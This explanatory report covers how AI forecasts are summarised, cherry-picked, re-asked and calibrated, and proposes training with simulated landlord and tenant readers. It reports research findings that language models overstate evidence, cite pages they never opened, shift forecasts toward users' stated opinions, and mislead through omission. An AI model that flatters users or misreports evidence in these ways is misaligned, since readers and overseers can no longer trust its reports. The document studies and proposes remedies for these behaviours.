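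Editors can probably qualify a claim without making a story much less believable. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate research conclusions in three forms. A conclusion in the past tense, such as that a treatment "was" effective, seemed slightly more credible than a general claim that it "is" effective. Adding "might" or "the study suggests" made a conclusion slightly less credible. The differences were at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The study did not test forecasts, but the result suggests that "In December 2026, an AI system gave a 55% chance" would lose little credibility by being specific about who made the forecast and when.

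### Summaries by AI systems

Many people now get summaries from a language model. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that turned a result about particular patients into a claim about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

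In one example, the original text reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of a diabetes drug improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people, compared with a placebo. The summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with diabetes. It left out the dose and the period, much as someone retelling a forecast can leave out its condition and date.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries. Claude models stayed close to the originals, while DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 often did not. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation. Some of the changes were minor, though, since replacing "was associated" with "is associated" counted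 as a broad generalisation.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. When Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, the certainty changed in 46% of cases for GPT-5.4, 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude and Gemini made findings more certain more often than less certain, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse. This time, instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported helped, reducing the average rate of these changes from 64% to 42% in a test of five smaller models.

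Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems that search the web and write reports. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that materially overstated the evidence ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. An AI judge rated the conclusions. When it rated a claim as materially overstated, a human checker agreed only 62% of the time, so the true rates may be lower.

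A summary may also pass through several AI systems before anyone reads it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay an invented news article about library renovations through 100 steps, asking it at each step to share the important parts. Across 100 such chains, about 9 of the article's 26 details survived on average. The city's name always survived, and dates survived 35% of the time. Percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within the first few steps.

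Few real summaries pass through 100 systems, and this result comes from a single article. But the article's most prominent number, the project's $4.7 million cost, lasted much better than the percentages, which came from a survey and an older project. A number may therefore be more likely to survive retelling if it is part of the main claim.

Models can also leave out of their answers information they have already worked out. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave 40 research questions from newly accepted papers to GPT-6 Astra. The model correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this plain. Assembling answers in a fixed format from the model's own classification and separate checks of the cited papers raised this to 95%. An AI forecaster could likewise produce its probabilities first and then put them into sentences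 with a fixed structure.

### Sentences that can stand alone

A forecast's number, date and condition should be in the same sentence as its claim, so that anyone who copies the whole sentence copies them too. A related problem arises in fact-checking software, which often splits a long text into separate claims. A claim such as "the chance is lower without it" means nothing on its own. Researchers call the solution decontextualization: rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense without the sentences around it. In 2024, Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett proposed that the rewritten sentence should stand alone while adding as little as possible.

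The paragraph recommended earlier for publishing a conditional forecast needs some of this treatment. It has no dates, and "the 15-point difference" is meaningless without the opening sentence. It also gives 40% both as the chance of a cap and as the chance that building falls without one, which someone could easily mix up. This version is safer to quote:

The December 2026 AI forecast gave the city council a 40% chance of adopting a rent cap before July 2027. It gave home building a 55% chance of falling by 2028 with a cap and a 40% chance without one, which makes 46% overall. The 15-point difference between the chances with and without a cap is not an estimate of the cap's effect, because a weak local economy could lead to both a rent cap and less home building.

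The past tense keeps these sentences true even if the system later changes its forecast. The table shows what readers see if someone quotes only one part.

| Part quoted | Earlier paragraph | New paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Both chances of a fall, but no dates | Both chances, with dates |
| Opening sentence, cut before "and" | 55% with the cap, but no dates | 55% with the cap, with dates |
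| Sentence with the overall figure | A 46% chance of "a fall", without saying in what | A 46% chance that home building falls by 2028 |
| Sentence about cause | A difference between two missing figures | Both figures and the warning, but no dates |

The landlords' association can still stop quoting before "and", which leaves out the 40%. One way to discourage this is to write "Home building is more likely to fall with a rent cap (55%) than without one (40%)", because half of that sentence sounds unfinished. But this wording also suggests more strongly that the cap would cause the fall. The mayor's office can quote the 46% sentence in full, and readers still won't learn that the council's decision matters to the forecast. Adding "55% with a rent cap, 40% without one" in brackets would solve that.

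The new paragraph is repetitive, has 110 words instead of 67, and reads a little like a contract. If a whole report were written this way, readers would skim it or ask a chatbot to shorten it, which would defeat the purpose. A sensible compromise is to use this style only for sentences that state a probability, and ordinary prose for the reasons. The publisher can also supply a headline, such as "AI forecast: 55% chance home building falls with rent cap, 40% without", so that journalists don't have to invent one.

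Nobody can stop a campaigner from deleting the 40% probability from a forecast or writing a new sentence, just as nobody can stop people from cropping a chart before sharing it. Sentences that make sense on their own mainly help honest people who copy and paste, and they make it easier to show what a dishonest person removed.

Stand-alone sentences may help less when people repeat a forecast from memory. In one of Graeber and colleagues' experiments, the forecasts gave both a numerical estimate and a percentage for confidence, and people still lost much more of the information about reliability than about the estimate. None of these experiments compared stand-alone sentences with ordinary ones. AI summaries are easier to control, because a developer can make the system copy forecast sentences word for word and paraphrase only the rest.

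### A link to the full forecast

A permanent link lets anyone check a quotation against the original. It should lead to the forecast as it stood on the date given in the quoted sentence, with a separate link to the latest version. If 48% replaced 55% on the page, an accurate quotation from December would look made up.

Seeing the original again improves accuracy. Jagiello and Hills split each of their chains after the fifth person, so that one sixth person saw only the fifth person's message and another also saw the original articles. The articles reduced the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but they did not make the messages significantly less negative. With only seven chains for each topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in negativity. A link to the original would probably help less, because a reader has to click it, while the sixth person had the articles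 on the screen. In the Illinois experiment on likelihood words, a table of definitions one click away barely helped.

AI systems often don't follow links either. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Giving Sonnet the full documents and telling it to match its claims to the evidence cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 61% to 25%. Neither step alone lowered the share nearly as much.

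Luna mostly relied on search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. The page behind the link should therefore open with the forecast, before any background or method. The new rent-cap paragraph is about 560 characters long, so it would just fit.

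## Asking again until the answer suits

Someone who dislikes an AI forecast can ask again and quote the new answer in full. The landlords' association can repeat its question until it gets a higher number, reword the question, mention its own opinion, try another company's system or go back to an old forecast that it preferred. A journalist who checks the quotation will find it accurate and complete, and would need a record of the other answers to see that it had been selected.

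### The highest of ten answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different numbers. Suppose a system's answers about whether home building will fall follow a bell curve around 46%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of ten such answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle:

46 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 54%

The lowest of ten answers averages about 38%. There is also a 91% chance that at least one of the ten is above 50%, which would let the landlords' association write that construction will probably fall.

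Some systems do vary this much. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that two runs of a forecaster built on a small language model differed by 6 points on average, even though each answer was the median of five attempts. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points if the answers follow a bell curve. Other systems are much steadier. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) put each of their questions about share prices to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model produced each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variation was between cases rather than between repeats of the same case. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5, the highest of ten answers would average 49%, and the chance of getting one above 50% would drop to 21%.

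A user who keeps getting the same answer from one system can switch to another. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) asked four models how likely each of 675 cancer trials was to run to completion. The average forecast ranged only from 66% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, so anyone who wanted to sound certain could choose it. Its forecasts scored worse than giving every trial the same average chance.

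### Questions that lean one way

Asking about the opposite outcome can also change the forecast. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 invented situations, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged more than that for 14 of the models, including 110% for GPT-5.4. It averaged 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

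Cho and Koshiyama call totals above 100% optimism and totals below it pessimism. But their score is the total minus 100, so a model that overrates whatever outcome the question names would also look optimistic. Either way, people can get a higher probability for the outcome they prefer by asking about it directly. Suppose a system's two answers total 110%, with the extra 10 points split evenly between them. Someone who asks whether construction will fall might be told 51%, while someone who asks whether it will hold up would then be told 59%. The landlords and the mayor's office could each quote a probability above 50% for their side.

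Users can also influence the answer through the background information they provide. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or unfavourable sentence, such as that a company's founder had ten years of experience or none, the two versions' forecasts differed by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of that difference may be justified, because experience matters. But the user decides which true facts to mention. A tenant could tell the system that the city has sped up permits, and a landlord could tell it that interest rates are rising.

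Even rewording a prompt without adding facts can change a model's answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared prompts that described the same options as gains or as losses. This rewording changed three models' advice considerably more than repeating the same prompt did.

Most people who ask leading questions are probably not trying to cheat. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people wrote a Google search on a topic such as future petrol prices or crime rates. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the searches leaned in one direction, and they had a weak tendency to lean towards what the person already believed (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In later studies, only 5% to 11% of people said they had worded their search to confirm their beliefs.

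Leung and Urminsky then assigned the wording at random. In a test with an AI chatbot, 774 people each read a ChatGPT-3.5 reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "gas prices will go up" or "gas prices will go down". Their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query by about half a standard deviation, for both petrol prices and crime rates, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. The effect was about the same as with Google for petrol prices and larger for crime rates.

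Asking people to correct for this themselves was not enough. In a small study of 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search helped more. It roughly halved the difference in beliefs between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and people who searched for its risks.

Broader answers seem more promising. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version of the chatbot gave the most relevant answer and the other covered several perspectives. People who got the broad answers ended up with more positive views of ageing and found the answers just as useful. This shows that breadth can change beliefs, but not that it brings opposing readers together. A Google study offers better evidence on that question. Giving everyone the same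 balanced search modestly weakened the link between their earlier and later beliefs. None of these topics was as divisive as a rent cap in a city of landlords and tenants, and Leung and Urminsky expect smaller benefits where people resist changing their minds.

### Forecasts that move towards the user

A user can also get a different number by stating an opinion. Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to agree with its user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with false beliefs 64% of the time on average. The study used questions with known answers. With a forecast, it is harder to tell sycophancy from a reasonable update, because the user's opinion can be evidence. For example, a builder who expects construction to fall may know about cancelled projects.

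*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by comparing three versions of each question. One contained no opinion, one said that another person expected the outcome, and one said that the user did. If a model's answer shifts more when the opinion is the user's than when it is someone else's, the extra shift is hard to justify as a response to evidence. The table applies the average shifts for three models to a forecast of 46%.

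| Model | No opinion | Another person expects a fall | The user expects a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 54% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version | 46% | 45% | 73% |

GPT-4o mini was the only model whose forecasts shifted by a statistically significant amount in response to another person's opinion. It showed little extra deference to the user, but a landlord could still have raised its forecast by about 10 points by stating an opinion. For preventing cherry-picking, the total shift matters more than whether it counts as flattery.

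These models are small or old, and only one of Atwell and colleagues' three tasks was forecasting (how a conversation would end). Newer evidence is mixed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that an empty challenge such as "Are you sure?" can make a model replace a correct answer. But Cho and Koshiyama found that two recent models' forecasts hardly changed when the situation was about "you" or "your friend" instead of a stranger. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, models more often sided with the source. A forecaster that has already gathered good evidence may therefore be harder to sway. None of these experiments tested the specialised systems that lead the forecasting rankings.

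Users may encourage the problem by how they check answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people check surprising answers more often than expected ones. In this model, an AI system looks most reliable when it moves its answers towards what the user already thinks. For example, a landlord who double-checks a forecast only when it is good news for tenants gives the system an incentive to do this.

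### Measuring contradictions with bets

If users can get different forecasts by asking about the same event in different ways, the system's probabilities contradict each other. Probabilities that obey the rules of probability, and so don't contradict each other, are called coherent. In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can guarantee a profit by betting at the odds they imply. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

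*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to test AI systems without waiting for events to happen. In the paper's example, a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A gambler could sell the system a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. The tests compare answers to small groups of related questions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should total 100%, two wordings of one question should get the same answer, and an event should be no more likely than something it implies.

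Andrews and Sarkar instead look for the most profitable combination of bets across a whole set of forecasts. They picked 100 pairs of a stock and a date, showed each model the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. Across all variations, the experiments covered 15 models and 365,100 queries.

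Their measure of incoherence is the largest profit that a gambler can guarantee for each dollar staked:

profit = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against it. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The sum is the gambler's profit in outcome *j*. The formula takes the lowest profit for each set of bets, then the highest of those minimums. The result is zero if the forecasts are coherent.

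In one example, a model gave these probabilities for the next day's return, measured in standard deviations:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Return from −1 up to 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return from 0 up to 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return from −1 up to 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. A gambler can buy a bet that pays a third of a dollar on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a bet that pays the same amount on the wide one. The two narrow bets cost 0.7833 / 3 = $0.2611, and the sale brings in 0.8167 / 3 = $0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, one narrow bet pays exactly what the gambler owes. If it lands outside, no bet pays. The gambler keeps about 1.1 cents in both cases.

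The profit also shows how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising the two smaller probabilities by 1.1 points each and lowering the largest by 1.1 would remove this contradiction, and no smaller set of changes would. But someone choosing what to quote can pick between two forecasts of the same event that differ by the full 3.3 points.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

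Irrelevant details made even the steadiest model, GPT-OSS-120B, less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person asking, some increased its incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note in which a user with no expertise gave a gut feeling of 70%. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, also had a significant effect. A relevant news headline about the company also increased incoherence.

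Questions that link several events, such as those about two stocks or several days, also produced more contradictions. This matters for the rent cap forecasts, which combine the council's vote with what happens to building. But all the evidence comes from share prices, and Andrews and Sarkar tested the notes and other variations on only one model.

### Consistent forecasts can be less accurate

Software can remove contradictions between forecasts by adjusting the numbers, but this may make a correct forecast less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and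 30%, the first forecast was correct and the change made it worse.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasons for each, and revise them together. They tested it on recent ForecastBench questions, starting from forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between answers that should total 100% |
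|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the numbers consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

Without the reasons, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. Averaging ten runs worked surprisingly well for such a simple method, but more than half of the contradictions remained.

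### One answer for everyone

An AI company can make repeated asking less useful by publishing only the average of many runs. If single answers average 46% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 20 has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Someone who keeps the highest of ten such averages will get about 48%, and will need 200 runs to get it, whereas the highest of ten single answers would be about 54%. The company should also show the spread, as in "46%, the average of 20 runs that ranged from 37% to 55%". Readers may mistake this range for the forecast's full uncertainty, so the company should label it as only the variation in the system's answers. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B would have almost no spread, although nobody can predict the next day's share prices that well.

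Averaging can't remove a bias that affects every run, such as one caused by the wording. To reduce that bias, the system can also answer the opposite question. If it gives a 51% chance that construction falls and a 59% chance that it doesn't, the second answer implies a 41% chance of a fall, and the average of 51% and 41% is 46%. This removes the bias completely only if the wording inflates both answers equally. Asking about related events together may work better. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared.

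The system could also rewrite leading questions before it forecasts, removing the user's opinion and mood but keeping any facts it can check. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction", though it did not do this consistently. The company can test whether the rewriting works by sending the same question from an imaginary landlord and an imaginary tenant. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measures sycophancy similarly, by testing whether a model would still agree if the user's premise were the opposite.

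The strongest protection is probably a single dated record for each question, so that the landlord and the tenant get the same stored answer however many times they ask. The record has to start before anyone sees an answer. Otherwise, the landlords' association could run the system privately until it liked the result and only then register the question. Bright Line Watch's fixed list of questions comes close to this, but researchers, not customers, choose the topics.

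Customers can get around such a record by asking about a fall of at least 5% instead of any fall, using another company's system, or running an open model on their own computer. Some have good reasons to keep their questions private. A company that can't publish its customers' questions could at least label each repeat answer, for example "fourth answer to this question". People could open new accounts to avoid the label, but that takes more effort than asking again from the same account.

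### New evidence and drift

A forecast on a permanent record must still be able to change when the facts change. Suppose the estimated chance that construction will fall with the cap in place changes as follows.

| Date | Chance of a fall with the cap | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 55% | First forecast |
| February 2027 | 52% | New version of the AI system, same evidence |
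| March 2027 | 48% | The council exempts new buildings from the cap |

In April, the landlords' association could still quote the 55% with its date, and most readers would not know that the figure was outdated. The page that a quotation links to should list every later revision. This also protects the company from accusations that it quietly changed its forecast.

The changes in the last two rows of the table have different causes. The March change is legitimate updating, because a new fact made a fall less likely. The February change is drift, meaning that the forecast moved without any new evidence about the city. Random variation, a new model or an edited prompt can all cause drift. Drift may make forecasts more accurate, but people shouldn't read it as news about building. The company labels each cause to stop the tenants' union from claiming that the exemption cut the risk by 7 points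 when it accounts for only 4.

To separate the two, the company can run the new version on the December evidence. But a newer model may have learned about later events during training. Fezzi's models could name the exact registry number of 43% to 69% of the cancer trials from a description of their design, so a model can identify a trial even when its title is hidden. If the company still has the old version, it can avoid this problem by running that version on the March evidence instead.

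A long record of revisions allows another check. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now, so over many questions, a good forecaster's revisions should raise forecasts about as much as they lower them. If forecasts regularly move towards what the customer wants after the customer complains, the system is probably giving in to pressure.

A forecast that never changes is suspicious too. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items and found that models changed their forecasts much less than human forecasters did. The models were small, and the humans may have been reacting to more than the one article. One model moved its probability in the same direction as the humans only 34% of the time, but this rose to 49% when the researchers asked only whether the news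 should move the forecast up, down or not at all. A system could therefore record that direction and the reason for it before calculating a new probability, so that readers can check whether the probability moved in the recorded direction.

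## Training a model to present its forecasts

Developers can train a model to forecast by comparing its probabilities with what later happened. To train it to present forecasts, they have to look at what people believe after reading its answers. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. It might correctly give home building a 55% chance of falling with the rent cap, then describe the risk so vividly that most readers expect a slump. A weaker model might make poor housing forecasts but leave readers with a fair idea of how unreliable they are.

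### What developers ask of their models

Some leading developers' published guidelines for model behavior already cover uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Under the 2025 version, models were also supposed to avoid percentages unless the user asked for them. Requesting a forecast presumably counts as asking, but a user who only wonders aloud whether to buy land in the city may be told "it could go either way" instead of being given a probability.

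Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, the models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. They should also avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, which is close to a ban on cherry-picking. But these rules apply only to what the model writes. An answer that gives the full rent-cap forecast follows both companies' guidelines, but the landlords' association can still quote only half of it.

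### Rewarding a model for what readers believe

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, showed how to train a model based on what its readers come to believe. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people make calibrated forecasts after reading its text.

A reader who has read text *z* answers question *x* with a forecast *f*(*x*, *z*). The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated across many questions. Because the definition depends on the reader, a text that leads a neutral reader to calibrated forecasts may not do the same for a landlord.

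Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on trivia questions. One topic was *Treasure Island*, the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel.

The first stage taught the model to express doubt. For each of 10,000 topics, the researchers generated eight paragraphs with the original model. Claude 2 then combined the eight into one summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, Claude 2 might give that answer 75% confidence. The researchers then trained the small model to write like the summaries.

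The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different texts and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. Each round had three steps:

1. The model wrote a paragraph about the topic of a question.
2. A simulated reader listed the answers that the paragraph suggested and gave each a probability.
3. The model received a reward based on the probability that the reader had given to the correct answer.

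The main part of the reward was the natural logarithm of that probability. Like the Brier score, it gives the model the best expected score for being honest. Suppose the model is considering two answers and the more likely one has a 60% chance of being right. If its text leaves the reader 60% sure of that answer and 40% sure of the other, the expected reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67. If the text leaves the reader 95% sure, the expected reward drops to −1.23, because the logarithm heavily penalizes a low probability on the right answer. The same formula can be used to train a model to forecast, but it would score the model's own probability.

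Finally, Band and colleagues had people read paragraphs by three versions of the model for each of 1,008 questions, and recorded each reader's top answer and confidence in it. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between readers' confidence and how often they were right.

| Version of the model | Readers' answers that were right | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
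| Trained only to get facts right | 59.6% | 40.4 points |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 16.3 points |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 11.6 points |

The version trained on facts stated nearly everything as certain, so its readers were almost 100% confident but right only 60% of the time. Readers of the fully trained version were right about as often and had a much better idea of when to doubt their answers.

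A comparison with GPT-4, using simulated readers, shows even more clearly that knowledge and presentation are separate skills. GPT-4's paragraphs led readers to the right answer 78% of the time, against 65% for the small trained model's. But the calibration error was 22 points for GPT-4's readers and 11 for the small model's. Asking GPT-4 to express its uncertainty in probabilities lowered the error by less than a point. Newer models may respond better to this request.

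The results have several limits. The questions were trivia with known answers, not future events. Calibration also got worse on unfamiliar subjects. The error was 34 points for simulated readers of biomedical paragraphs, although it was 62 for the version trained on facts. The human readers were also carefully selected. Only 32 of 117 applicants passed a first test, and the researchers kept the best 15 after a second. They later dropped five whose answers stopped agreeing with Claude's. Dropping them was meant to remove careless work, but it probably also made the remaining people look more like the simulated reader.

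### Later work on simulated listeners

*LACIE* (2024) uses a similar idea called listener-aware training. One model, the speaker, writes several answers to a question, and another, the listener, accepts or rejects each according to how confident it sounds. Training favours correct answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. With this training, the chance that the listener trusted a random right answer more than a random wrong one rose by about 21 percentage points across three speaker models, and its calibration error fell by about 8 points.

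*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence that a sentence conveys as a spread of interpretations instead of a single number, because readers interpret the same phrase differently. The system estimates this spread for an answer and corrects its average, using data on how often similar answers were right. It then looks up phrases that convey the corrected confidence and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% without retraining the original model.

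However, language models supplied the interpretations, and the system is not designed to make readers agree more. Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure of how surprised readers would be by the truth. It penalises a wrong impression less when readers disagree about how confident the sentence sounds, so using it as a training reward might encourage vague wording.

*LACIE*'s and Yeh's results depend on simulated readers, but some evidence suggests that calibrated confidence helps people too. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed people different kinds of scores for how accurate an AI system's explanation of an image was. Differences in the scores' calibration explained about 60% of the variation in how accurate people's decisions were and in how much they relied on the system when they should not have. The 60% is rough because the experiment compared only a few kinds of scores.

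*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) is more relevant to cherry-picking. In its formal model of conversation, a speaker can lie about a fact, state it truthfully or leave it out, and the listener's beliefs change after each message. A developer can therefore measure how an omission affects the listener's beliefs, even if everything the speaker says is true.

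None of these methods includes a reader who hopes for a particular answer. Band and colleagues told their human readers to interpret the text literally and ignore what they already knew, which made sense for testing whether the text conveyed the model's confidence. But in Strueder and colleagues' experiment, the women could report a survival rate correctly, and many were still more hopeful about their own baby. Training with literal readers does not reward a model for finding wording that prevents this.

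### Adding readers who want opposite answers

No published method appears to train a model on readers with opposite wishes, so this is a proposal. A developer would simulate a landlord who hopes the forecast will count against the rent cap and a tenant who hopes it will not. Both would start with the same belief about building and read the same text, so that any difference in their beliefs afterwards comes from their wishes.

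Let *p* be the system's forecast and *b*ᵣ the belief of reader *r* after reading. The developer could train the model to make the worst-off reader as accurate as possible, by minimising

max over *r* of (*b*ᵣ − *p*)²

Alternatively, the developer could minimise the average error plus a penalty for the reader gap:

average over *r* of (*b*ᵣ − *p*)² + λ × |*b*_landlord − *b*_tenant|

The number λ sets how heavily the gap counts. Minimising this total is the same as rewarding accuracy and subtracting a multiple of the gap from the reward.

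Both formulas compare beliefs with the forecast instead of the outcome, so the developer doesn't have to wait until 2028 to see what happens to building. Readers who believe the forecast also get the best expected Brier score if it is well calibrated, but if it is wrong, they will be wrong too, and changing the presentation can't fix that.

The accuracy part is essential because a text can close the gap without informing anyone. Suppose the landlord and the tenant both start at 30% and the forecast with the cap is 55%. The beliefs in this table are invented.

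| Text | Landlord's belief | Tenant's belief | Reader gap | Squared error of each reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Home building has a 55% chance of falling with the cap and 40% without it" | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 25 |
| "The effect on home building is hard to predict" | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 625 |
| "Home building will almost certainly fall" | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 1,600 |

Training a model only to shrink the gap would favor either of the last two texts over the first. The vague one gives readers no information, so they keep the belief they started with, and the misleading one gives both readers the same wrong belief. Even with the accuracy part, the problem returns if λ is too high. The first text scores 25 + 10λ and the vague one scores 625, so training favors the vague text when λ is above 60.

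Training for the worst-off reader avoids choosing λ. It also limits the gap between readers, because if nobody's belief is more than 5 points from the forecast, no two readers can be more than 10 points apart. But one stubborn reader can determine the score. If the simulated landlord believes 90% regardless of the text, the worst error is always at least 35 points, and the tenant could be 35 points off without making the score any worse. Adding the average error to the formula would reward the model for reducing the tenant's error too.

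The developer should also ask each reader several questions, without telling the model which ones. If readers only have to estimate the chance of a fall with the cap, the model can leave out the 40% chance without it and not be penalized. The omission would be penalized if readers might also have to estimate that chance or the difference between the two. This applies the earlier test for cherry-picking, which is whether the missing part would have changed the reader's answer to their own question.

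### Can a language model imitate a motivated reader?

The proposal works only if simulated landlords and tenants misread forecasts in roughly the way real ones do. The usual way to simulate a reader is to give a model a persona, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. The evidence that personas work is mixed, and most direct comparisons with people are discouraging.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law, and those who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. The researchers gave the models the same materials, mostly without personas, and found no strong match with the human results in any experiment. Adding demographic personas to one experiment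 did not improve the match.

Many of the models also declined to give opinions, and only three of the ten answered often enough in all four experiments. A model is useless as a simulated tenant if it says that it is an AI and has no opinion on rent caps. Most of the models were small or old, so current ones may do better.

Pate and colleagues acknowledge that other research did find effects that resemble motivated reasoning when models had personas. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), for example, models summarised legal material from the viewpoint of different legal roles. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that left-wing and right-wing personas made models' support for political messages more polarised, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques. A persona can therefore make a model take sides, but it is much less clear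 that the model then makes the same mistakes, of the same size, as a person on that side.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models could predict individual people's views. The 391 participants, all in Britain, gave their views before and after reading Reddit comments about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, and the models predicted each person's final view. When given the person's initial view, five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction, but their typical errors were still 0.6 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

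The models gave too many neutral answers. Real people often kept the same view, whereas the models' answers changed more often but by smaller amounts. Describing the person's demographics and personality had no consistent effect on accuracy, and models that were not given the person's initial view failed altogether.

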